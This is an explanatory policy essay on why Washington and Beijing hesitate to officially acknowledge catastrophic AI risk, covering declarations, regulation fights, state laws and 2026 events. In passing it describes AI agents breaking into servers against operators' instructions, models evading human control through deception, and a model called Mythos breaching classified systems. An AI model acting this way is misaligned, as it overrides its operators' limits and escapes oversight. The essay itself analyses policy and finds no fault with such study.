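# Why Washington and Beijing resist officially acknowledging catastrophic AI risk

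## What counts as officially acknowledging catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or lasting damage to a society, whether through misuse, an accident or people losing control of the systems they built. Researchers and company executives have warned about it for years. Governments find this harder to do, because when officials state in their government's name that the danger is real, voters and companies at home ask what they will do about it, and rivals abroad look for an advantage in the admission. Official acknowledgment matters most for the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading AI models.

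In 2023 Washington and Beijing both joined a declaration that contains the word "catastrophic", and each has since published its own texts on some of the dangers. Whether they have officially acknowledged catastrophic risk therefore depends a good deal on what counts as acknowledgment.

### The risks in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as the technology improves. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which governments agreed at the summit Britain hosted that November, defines it in roughly this way. It applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to some specialised systems with harmful capabilities.

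The same text distinguishes two sources of danger, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what people meant it to do. In misuse, the model does what a user asks, and the user wants to cause harm, for example by getting a missing step in making a pathogen or finding a vulnerability in a hospital's network. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Accidents are a related case, in which a system fails at an important task and causes damage before anyone can switch it off.

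The remedies differ too. To prevent misuse, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, refuse certain requests or screen customers. Those measures don't help much if the system itself is the problem, in which case its operators need to understand what it is doing and have a reliable way to shut it down. The categories can overlap. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers while pursuing an assignment, against its operators' instructions, has carried out a cyberattack and may also have escaped their control.

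Discussing AI's social harms, even at length, does not count as acknowledging a risk of mass death. Bias, invasions of privacy, lost jobs and widespread faked images can all be serious, and governments discuss them fairly freely. The Bletchley Declaration covers fairness, privacy and bias in one paragraph and frontier AI in the next, although it mentions disinformation in both.

Misuse also seems easier for a government to acknowledge than loss of control, because the government can blame someone, usually a terrorist or a hostile state, and describe the threat in the ordinary language of national security. With loss of control, the danger comes from the product itself, which is made by companies that the government is counting on for growth and military strength.

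### Five ways in which statements differ

An official acknowledgment is a statement by someone entitled to speak for a government that catastrophic AI risk is real. Such statements differ greatly in weight, depending on who speaks, which risk they name, how likely or serious they consider it, whether they speak alone or with another government, and whether any action accompanies the statement.

Whether Washington has acknowledged grave AI risks depends partly on who speaks for it. Three senior officials signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which names such risks: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Donald Trump's contribution to the plan is an opening quotation about technological dominance. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could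 threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 can similarly be read as the view of the government or of experts. The guidance document was published in September 2025 under the names of a standards committee and a computer emergency centre, both under the country's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats it as evidence of what technical experts and policy advisers think. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, credits the drafting to "the Chinese government", working with research institutions and companies. Both descriptions are defensible, which helps the government if it later wants to invoke the text or play it down.

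Official texts use hedged language about the likelihood of catastrophe. The Bletchley Declaration refers to the "potential" for catastrophic harm, and the American plan says the most powerful systems "may pose" new risks. The Chinese framework, as China Daily reported it, says the possibility that AI becomes self-aware and tries to break free of human control cannot be ruled out. None of these phrases gives a probability, and each commits its government to little more than the view that the risk is above zero. The Bletchley Declaration makes a strong claim about how serious the harm could be but a weak one about how likely it is.

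An acknowledgment is unilateral if one government makes it alone, and joint if the United States and China make it together, in one text or in agreed parallel statements. For example, the two governments issued parallel statements after a summit in Washington in September 2026. Each published its own readout, a government's summary of a meeting, which may differ from the other side's. The American readout is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an almost identical item, but uses "AI" where the American text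 uses "super intelligence".

The table sets the fact sheet beside the other three texts.

| Statement | Who speaks | Risk named | How likely or serious | Alone or jointly | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, among them the US and China, and the European Union | Misuse and "issues of control" | "Potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Jointly, with many others | Shared research and further summits; each country sets its own policy |
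| Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House, over three officials' names | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, new security vulnerabilities | "May pose" risks "in the near future" | Alone | Federal testing of models in partnership with developers |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025, as described by Sheehan and Singer | Two bodies under China's internet regulator | Weapons misuse and loss of human control | Talk of "extreme situations" | Alone | Suggested countermeasures, such as circuit breakers; not binding |
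| Fact sheet, September 2026, as quoted by The Korea Times | The White House | None in particular | Not stated | American text with a Chinese counterpart | Further talks by November; a channel for incidents |

In these four texts, stronger language did not come with more concrete commitments. The governments at Bletchley used the gravest language but made the loosest promises. The White House fact sheet named no particular danger, yet the same passage announced something that two bureaucracies now have to build. Four texts are too few to establish a rule, but they show that ranking by vocabulary alone would be misleading.

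Two of the rows are hard to classify. The fact sheet acknowledges that AI carries risks, but reading more into it would be a stretch. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel between Washington and Beijing, or what each side would have to tell the other. One can argue that nobody sets up a special line for trivial malfunctions, but until the two governments settle those questions, readers who take "incidents" to mean "catastrophe" are making their own inference.

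The Action Plan is harder to classify. Its passage on frontier models refers to AI that could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The passage doesn't use the word "catastrophic", but most people who use the word have weapons of this kind in mind. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) took the plan to acknowledge "what many experts fear". In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) also welcomed the passage for correctly identifying the risk. By the definition above, the passage is an official acknowledgment of catastrophic misuse.

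The plan does not directly address loss of control, in which operators cannot stop an AI system. It comes close in a section on research, which concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that this makes any one system's behaviour hard to predict. The section recommends a federal programme on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and AI control, but the reason it gives is that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This treats control as a matter of making systems reliable enough to use. The plan's introduction does promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", a phrase broad enough to cover loss of control and nearly anything else.

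### Acknowledging a risk and agreeing to act on it

A government that acknowledges a risk has made a claim about the world, but has not agreed to do anything about the risk. It could regulate its own companies, limit how fast they train or release more capable models, or let outsiders inspect its laboratories. It could do any one of these without the others.

Some governments have clearly acknowledged catastrophic AI risk without agreeing to binding limits. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm, but they also recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" and endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. No country undertook to pass a law, delay a model or admit an inspector. The contrast is stronger in the American Action Plan. In a section against "onerous regulation", the White House calls AI "far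 too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and some twenty pages later the plan discusses weapons and cyberattacks. The officials who signed the plan evidently saw no contradiction between the two passages, which are logically compatible.

Most objections to acknowledgment still rest on a political prediction that the statement will lead to one of the commitments. Pointing out that the two are logically distinct does not refute that prediction, and official texts do have consequences that their signatories never promised. The Action Plan contains a few hints of how this might happen. It suggests that regulators should, over time, explore using AI evaluations in applying existing law. It goes further on biology, warning that AI could open new pathways for people who want to synthesise harmful pathogens. It proposes requiring federally funded research institutions to use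 DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" (text reproduced with staff comments in CNAS, 2025). A named AI risk therefore led to a proposed binding rule within a single document, from an administration hostile to AI regulation. However, the rule would apply to laboratories that order genetic material, not to AI developers.

Opponents of acknowledgment can cite that example as proof that naming a danger creates pressure for rules, while their critics can reply that officials kept control over the final rule. Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn such guidance documents into binding standards much faster than the American one does.

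Advocates hope for two things from an acknowledgment, even one with no commitment attached. The first is a mandate for civil servants who want to test models for dangerous abilities. They need money, staff and the cooperation of companies, all of which are easier to get when the government has stated that the danger exists. Caleb Withers, a commentator at the Washington think tank CNAS, made roughly this point about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates frontier models. It had been unclear whether CAISI would survive the change of administration in 2025, and he hoped that its central role in the plan would let it approach industry and recruit people with "renewed confidence and credibility". CAISI later arranged to test companies' models before release, which Cybersecurity Dive called the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead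 of such threats. This is consistent with Withers's hope, but it does not establish that the plan's wording led to the arrangement, and the product improvements that officials expected from the testing were voluntary.

The other hope is that official acknowledgment will show each government what its rival believes. If officials in Washington and Beijing both privately worry about losing control of an advanced system, but see only the other side's rush for more capable models, each may conclude that caution would help an opponent who doesn't share the worry. A public statement gives the other side some evidence of concern, and a joint statement gives more, since each government has watched the other accept the wording. British ministers wanted something like this from Bletchley. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament described the declaration as an initial mutual understanding,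 and the government's own summary, quoted in McCarron's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*, referred to "shared agreement and responsibility on the risks". Both phrases describe an aim, and a government can sign a declaration for show, so a rival has to judge whether the signature reflects real concern. One clue is the intended audience. Sheehan and Singer argue that a text written mainly for domestic ministries and developers, as they judge the Chinese framework to be, is more likely to show what officials really think than one written for diplomats.

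In 2026 the main occasions for the two governments to speak together are the meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping. They met in Beijing in May and in Washington during Xi's state visit, which Xinhua dates to 23–25 September. CNA reported that both have confirmed they will meet next in Shenzhen in November, when China hosts the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

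## The American fear that admitting the risk would justify regulation

One American objection to an official acknowledgment has little to do with China. People who raise it fear what would happen at home, where the government's words could turn up in bills, agency files and lawsuits. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the government admits that AI might cause a catastrophe, the burden of proof moves from those who want rules to those who oppose them.
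2. Legislators, agencies and courts stand ready to use the admission.
3. The rules that follow would cost more than they save, or would protect large companies from smaller rivals.
4. The government should therefore not make the admission.

An official could privately think an AI catastrophe quite possible and still keep quiet, for fear that others would use an admission of the risk to justify regulation. That fear is a prediction about how people would respond, so evidence about the abilities of AI models can't settle it. The relevant evidence is what American institutions have done with such admissions so far, and what they have done without them.

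### Vance, Sacks and Trump

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of this argument in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He told the assembled leaders that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Dmitracova reported in *Excessive regulation could 'kill' AI industry*. He also said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, the government should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent, as quoted in Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*. But he also assured them that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as quoted in Hodges (2025), *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

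Eight months later the same suspicion led to a public quarrel. Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, published a speech in his newsletter as *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He described something "fiendishly complex" going on inside AI systems that their makers could not fully explain or predict. According to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, he accused many people of pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity, and argued that they would have to acknowledge the threat before anyone could tame it.

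David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by asking for requirements that its smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

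Clark had asked people to admit a danger, and Sacks took the request as part of a campaign for regulation. Yet three months earlier Sacks had signed the Action Plan, which included a passage on AI-assisted weapons, so he can't have objected to every official mention of grave risk. He seems to have objected to the people giving the warning and to what he thought they wanted. Clark called the attack "perplexing", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

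Trump put it more bluntly in September 2026, after Amodei called on the industry to slow down and several of his competitors agreed. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In a second post, he wondered why executives wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" and compared the safety warnings to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*. But he also claimed in the first post, which The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* reproduces, that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If he is right, officials can't prevent the government from having that power by keeping quiet about the risk.

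Vance's position that month was more complicated. On a podcast, he told AI developers who think they are building Frankenstein to stop or to build defences, and not to come to the government for regulation. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* reports that in the same answer he said everyone he knew considered Amodei sincere and that the call for a slowdown was "not about regulatory capture". The National Memo's *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes him telling reporters that the companies' enthusiasm for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan Horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) says he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the country ahead of China. By then, at least for Vance, the dispute was about which rules to have and who should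 write them.

### How a sentence could become a rule

An official statement could lead to regulation by four routes, and the statement itself would matter much more in some than in others.

In Congress, sponsors often open a bill with findings, a list of facts that they treat as established. Findings aren't binding, but they give colleagues a reason to vote for the bill, and judges sometimes consult them when a company challenges the law. A sponsor who can quote the White House on mass-casualty risks has less to prove than one who must quote a think tank, and members of the president's party may find it awkward to vote against a bill that quotes the White House.

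A federal agency would need more than an official acknowledgment of the risk to regulate AI. Agencies can make rules only where Congress has given them authority, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency's record lacks reasons and evidence for it. An acknowledgment would strengthen that record but wouldn't give the agency authority. Since 2024, federal courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of ambiguous statutes.

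Opponents of AI regulation have a precedent to worry about in climate policy. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and the Clean Air Act then required it to set emission standards for new cars. The Trump administration later moved to repeal the finding because the standards depended on it. This is about as close as American law comes to making an official statement lead automatically to regulation, and it happened because Congress had already passed a statute requiring the agency to act on such a finding. Congress has passed no similar law for frontier AI, so acknowledging the risk would not automatically require regulation.

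State legislatures could also use a federal statement. They would have less evidence to gather, and federal officials would find it harder to tell a state it was overreacting to a danger they had themselves described.

Finally, an official warning could help plaintiffs sue AI companies. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. If the government had publicly warned that frontier models could help someone attack a power grid, a developer whose model was used in such an attack would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. An official warning might also add little evidence of foreseeability, since AI companies have published so many warnings about their own products.

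The first of these routes can open quickly, at least in rhetoric, as an episode in November 2026 shows. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people, VOA reported, and he urged AI researchers to leave the "default path". He still strongly believed that a future in which people have more power over their lives was possible, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

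Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, reposted the essay the same day. She asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to issue warnings before Congress regulated the industry. She wrote that Congress's top priority must be to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and that this could not wait until 2027. In the passages that VOA and Common Dreams quote, Wang asked the industry to change course but did not ask for a pause or a ban.

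People who fear official acknowledgment can reasonably argue that if a member of Congress can use an executive's essay as grounds for a ban within a day, she could do more with a statement from the president. But Wang holds no government office. Ansari found her material without any help from the White House, and she would presumably have found it elsewhere if Wang had written nothing. She is also one of 435 representatives, and she only published a post.

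The added effect of an official statement would depend on undecided legislators. Some of them may dismiss the companies' warnings as marketing or as a bid for regulatory capture. They would give more weight to a warning from the government because Sacks and Vance have taught them to distrust the companies. In that sense, the capture charge makes an official acknowledgment more valuable to those who want rules.

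### What Washington's own admissions led to

The Bletchley Declaration is a poor test of the argument, because the main American rule came first. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit opened. The declaration did not lead Congress to pass a frontier AI law.

Biden's order is a better test. It singled out models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, and gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third went further than Trump's Action Plan later did. Using a Korean War-era law on defence production, Biden required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The Commerce Department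 proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but had not finished the rule when Trump took office.

Trump rescinded the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty lost its legal basis. CAISI, which the Biden administration had set up under another name, survived. Although the order contained the gravest language an American government had put into one of its own orders, companies had to file reports for less than fifteen months and never needed a licence to train or release a model.

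People who fear a slippery slope have some evidence here. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes how Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies in July and September 2023. By the end of October, the order had made part of what they promised compulsory. However, the same president wanted both the promises and the order, so it is hard to tell whether the first step caused the second. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations has lasted longer than the order itself, and later bills in Utah and in Congress use it to define which developers the rules would cover.

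A second case comes from Trump's own administration. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, then confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The essay credits his statement with prompting an executive order on government reviews of models before release. It also reports that the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a scaled-back version, after which Anthropic disabled both models.

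This account comes from an advocate, and its causal claim needs some care. Crowell & Moring also link the June order to the cyber risks of frontier models, but they say only that those risks "seemingly" lay behind it, and they don't mention Rudd. Even in the advocate's account, the reviews were voluntary. For the harsher measure, the administration used export-control powers it already had, so it needed no finding by Congress and no new regulator. That supports Trump's boast about existing power more than it supports the fear that admitting the risk is what makes regulation possible.

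### States that did not wait

If official silence in Washington held regulation back, the states should have stayed quiet too. Several did not.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict frontier AI bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics to study the subject. Their report gave the legislature evidence that did not depend on the federal government admitting the risk, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

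New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, that December. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, which also mentions new California laws on validating AI auditors. The firm attributes this wave of laws partly to recent break-ins by AI agents.

The Action Plan came out two months before Newsom signed California's law, and its passage on weapons could conceivably have helped the bill. But the law also covers loss of control, and the officials who wrote the plan were campaigning against such rules.

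Open opposition from the White House stopped a similar bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration's own Action Plan, published seven months before the letter, does not seem to have prevented it from opposing the bill.

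Silence about the risk did not stop states from regulating AI, so opponents of state rules have tried to override them through federal preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same subject. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's accounts and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| When | Attempt at preemption | What became of it by early December 2026 |
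|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws | The department joined a challenge to Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled |
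| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Still a proposal to Congress |
| June 2026 | A House discussion draft with a three-year freeze | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against such a freeze |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that conflicting state laws already give way by implication | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would bar new state duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

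The proposed rewriting of the FRONTIER Act matters most. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In November her party won both houses of Congress, and on the 19th she published an outline that would change the bill's federal standard from a maximum for state laws to a minimum. States could keep stricter laws, but the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a report that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

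The fight over preempting state AI laws exposes a problem with refusing to acknowledge the risk for fear of justifying regulation. A politician who wants one light national standard instead of many state laws needs Congress to pass it, and Congress can hardly legislate on catastrophic AI risk while denying that the risk exists. Executive action does not easily solve this problem. Under the Federal Trade Commission's theory, a state law gives way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, so state laws have less to conflict with when the federal government has done little about a danger.

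Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Washington would first have to accept that responsibility publicly. By staying silent, it leaves the subject to California, New York and Illinois, which is roughly what the opponents of regulation wanted to avoid.

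### What the rules would cost and whom they would help

Even if admitting the risk led to regulation, the objection holds only if that regulation would be bad, either because it cost too much or because it favoured the biggest companies.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

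Another problem with using the estimate here is that it covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025 by the association's count. Most of the supposed saving comes from businesses adopting AI more readily, and it's not obvious that a hospital or a bank would adopt it more slowly because a handful of developers had to publish safety plans. A fair comparison would also subtract the harm that the rules prevent. For catastrophic risk, this means multiplying a small and disputed probability by an enormous loss, and reasonable people can get answers that differ a thousandfold. The rules may cost more than they save, but nobody has shown that they would.

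The claim about incumbents is easier to check against the legislation. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Utah's bill used the same threshold and placed its heaviest duties on companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year. Rules with these thresholds apply to the incumbents and exempt nearly all of their would-be competitors, so the kind of law Anthropic backed seems poorly suited to capturing its regulators.

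Schruers, the head of the trade group, makes a better case for small firms. He argued at a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements weigh most on smaller businesses and might drive some services out of some states, and that states could define AI products differently. His examples came largely from online child safety and age checks. These burdens are real, but they come from having many different rules at once, and a single federal law on frontier models could avoid them. A start-up might also worry about eventually crossing a threshold, or about big customers demanding the same audits from every supplier.

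Large companies can gain privileged access without any law. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how the government would deal with frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public could not read the resulting arrangements and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Anyone worried about capture has as much reason to worry about private understandings between officials and the largest companies as about public laws.

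### An accord without licences

On 29 September 2026 Trump tried to address the risk without regulation. He and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.

The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models did not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team would check that these controls worked, an independent auditor would assess them, and a committee of each company's board would receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length.

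The accord acknowledges more than it first seems to. Trump signed the accord himself, unlike the Action Plan, and did so two weeks after dismissing safety fears as a hoax. Its promise to stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways also concerns something close to loss of control. But the passages above don't indicate how severe the harm could be, and a reader could take them to be about ordinary computer security.

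The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company does not need permission to train or release a model, and the auditors report to its board. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article also quotes a sentence from the accord that opponents of regulation might object to: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

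It is not clear that the accord has started the slide toward regulation that they fear. The law firm Crowell & Moring finds many of the accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill in July, before the accord. Trahan is now drafting a version that would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her party's victory in November explains these changes at least as well as the accord does.

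The accord may still have weakened one argument against legislation. The signatories declared that they would adopt these controls whether or not the law required them. If they meant it, a statute with the same content would impose little on them beyond paperwork, penalties and the loss of freedom to change their minds, and Trump's talk of bankruptcy would be hard to defend. Opponents of legislation can equally say that a law is unnecessary if the companies are already doing what it would require, but no public authority can check whether they are.

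The accord also raises the worry about incumbents. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may create antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The group will have to decide how much risk to acknowledge in a report that a Democratic Congress will read.

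### Whether silence makes later rules harsher

People who favour acknowledgment accept much of this objection but reply that silence only delays regulation until after an accident, when frightened legislators have little time and no patience with the industry. Clark apparently holds a version of this view. A commentary on his speech, quoted by disktnk (2025), describes him as worried about a crisis like the nuclear industry's, in which drastic policy changes derail development.

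History supports part of this fear, because disasters do bring hasty and costly rules. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which granted broad new surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators imposed expensive new requirements on American reactors.

The reply also depends on the claim that an earlier admission would have led to milder rules, and the nuclear example suggests otherwise. Washington had acknowledged the danger of a reactor catastrophe decades before Three Mile Island. Congress passed a law in 1957 to limit the industry's liability for one, and reactor operators needed licences. They still faced strict new rules after the 1979 accident. The reply is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require comparing similar accidents in industries where the government had conceded the danger beforehand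 and in industries where it had not.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a weak test because none of them was a catastrophe. The state laws that followed break-ins by AI agents mostly require transparency, incident reports and audits, which are not panicked measures. The sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models fit the reply's prediction more closely, since the administration had no settled procedure for a dangerous model and used export controls instead. But if Persuasion's account is right, a senior official had already publicly described what Mythos could do, so the restrictions did not follow official silence.

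Two developments suggest what might follow a worse incident. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. They also report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to assess the causes and advise Congress on how to respond.

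## Who in American politics gains or loses from an acknowledgment

An official White House warning about catastrophic AI risk would hurt some groups in American politics and help others, and several of these groups are themselves divided. People who say that such a warning would justify regulation usually argue that it would harm the whole country.

### Investors and laboratories

Technology investors probably have the most to lose. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists with large stakes in AI companies, need those companies to release and sell products quickly. They are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections). The network favors a single light federal framework instead of state laws. If the president said AI might cause mass deaths, the network's candidates would find light rules harder to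 defend. Advisers like Sacks, who has since left the White House, would have to explain why they called similar warnings fear-mongering. The investors could still gain if the acknowledgment helped Congress pass a light federal framework.

They don't all agree on tactics. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October 2026 and said he would not donate to it again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

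The frontier laboratories have issued many of the warnings, so an official acknowledgment would support what they already say. It could also bring them audits, lawsuits and delayed releases. The laboratories were on opposite sides in the 2026 campaign. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a super PAC for candidates who want more government oversight. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the opposing group, Leading the Future. OpenAI is also divided internally, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million when employees objected.

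### The right

China hawks, who see Beijing above all as a military and economic rival, would rather officials acknowledge that a model could help someone build a weapon than that nobody may be able to control it. The weapons risk gives hawks another reason to keep advanced chips out of China. If control is the worry, the obvious next step is to talk to China about restraint, and a hawk who agrees to that risks looking soft on Beijing.

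Trump's cabinet is divided over China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling it American chips, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An official warning about weapons would probably strengthen Bessent's position.

The populist right has little to lose from an acknowledgment. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic one, proposed that developers submit their most advanced models to federal evaluation before release. A month later Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Neither Hawley nor Bannon depends on the goodwill of AI investors, and if Trump acknowledged the risk,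 he would confirm what they have been telling his voters.

Some of those voters have already organised. Nick Owens, a Trump delegate at the 2024 Republican convention, co-founded a group that helped Ohio residents draft ten ballot measures against large data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The Post Millennial's *Voters deliver backlash against data centers, AI* reports that he started the group after a developer bought about 1,000 acres of farmland near his home.

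### Democrats

Democrats who favour regulation would gain most directly. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado and won seats in the new House with help from Public First, could quote a Republican president in support of a federal bill. But their party might find it harder to campaign against Trump on AI risk if he adopted their view of the danger.

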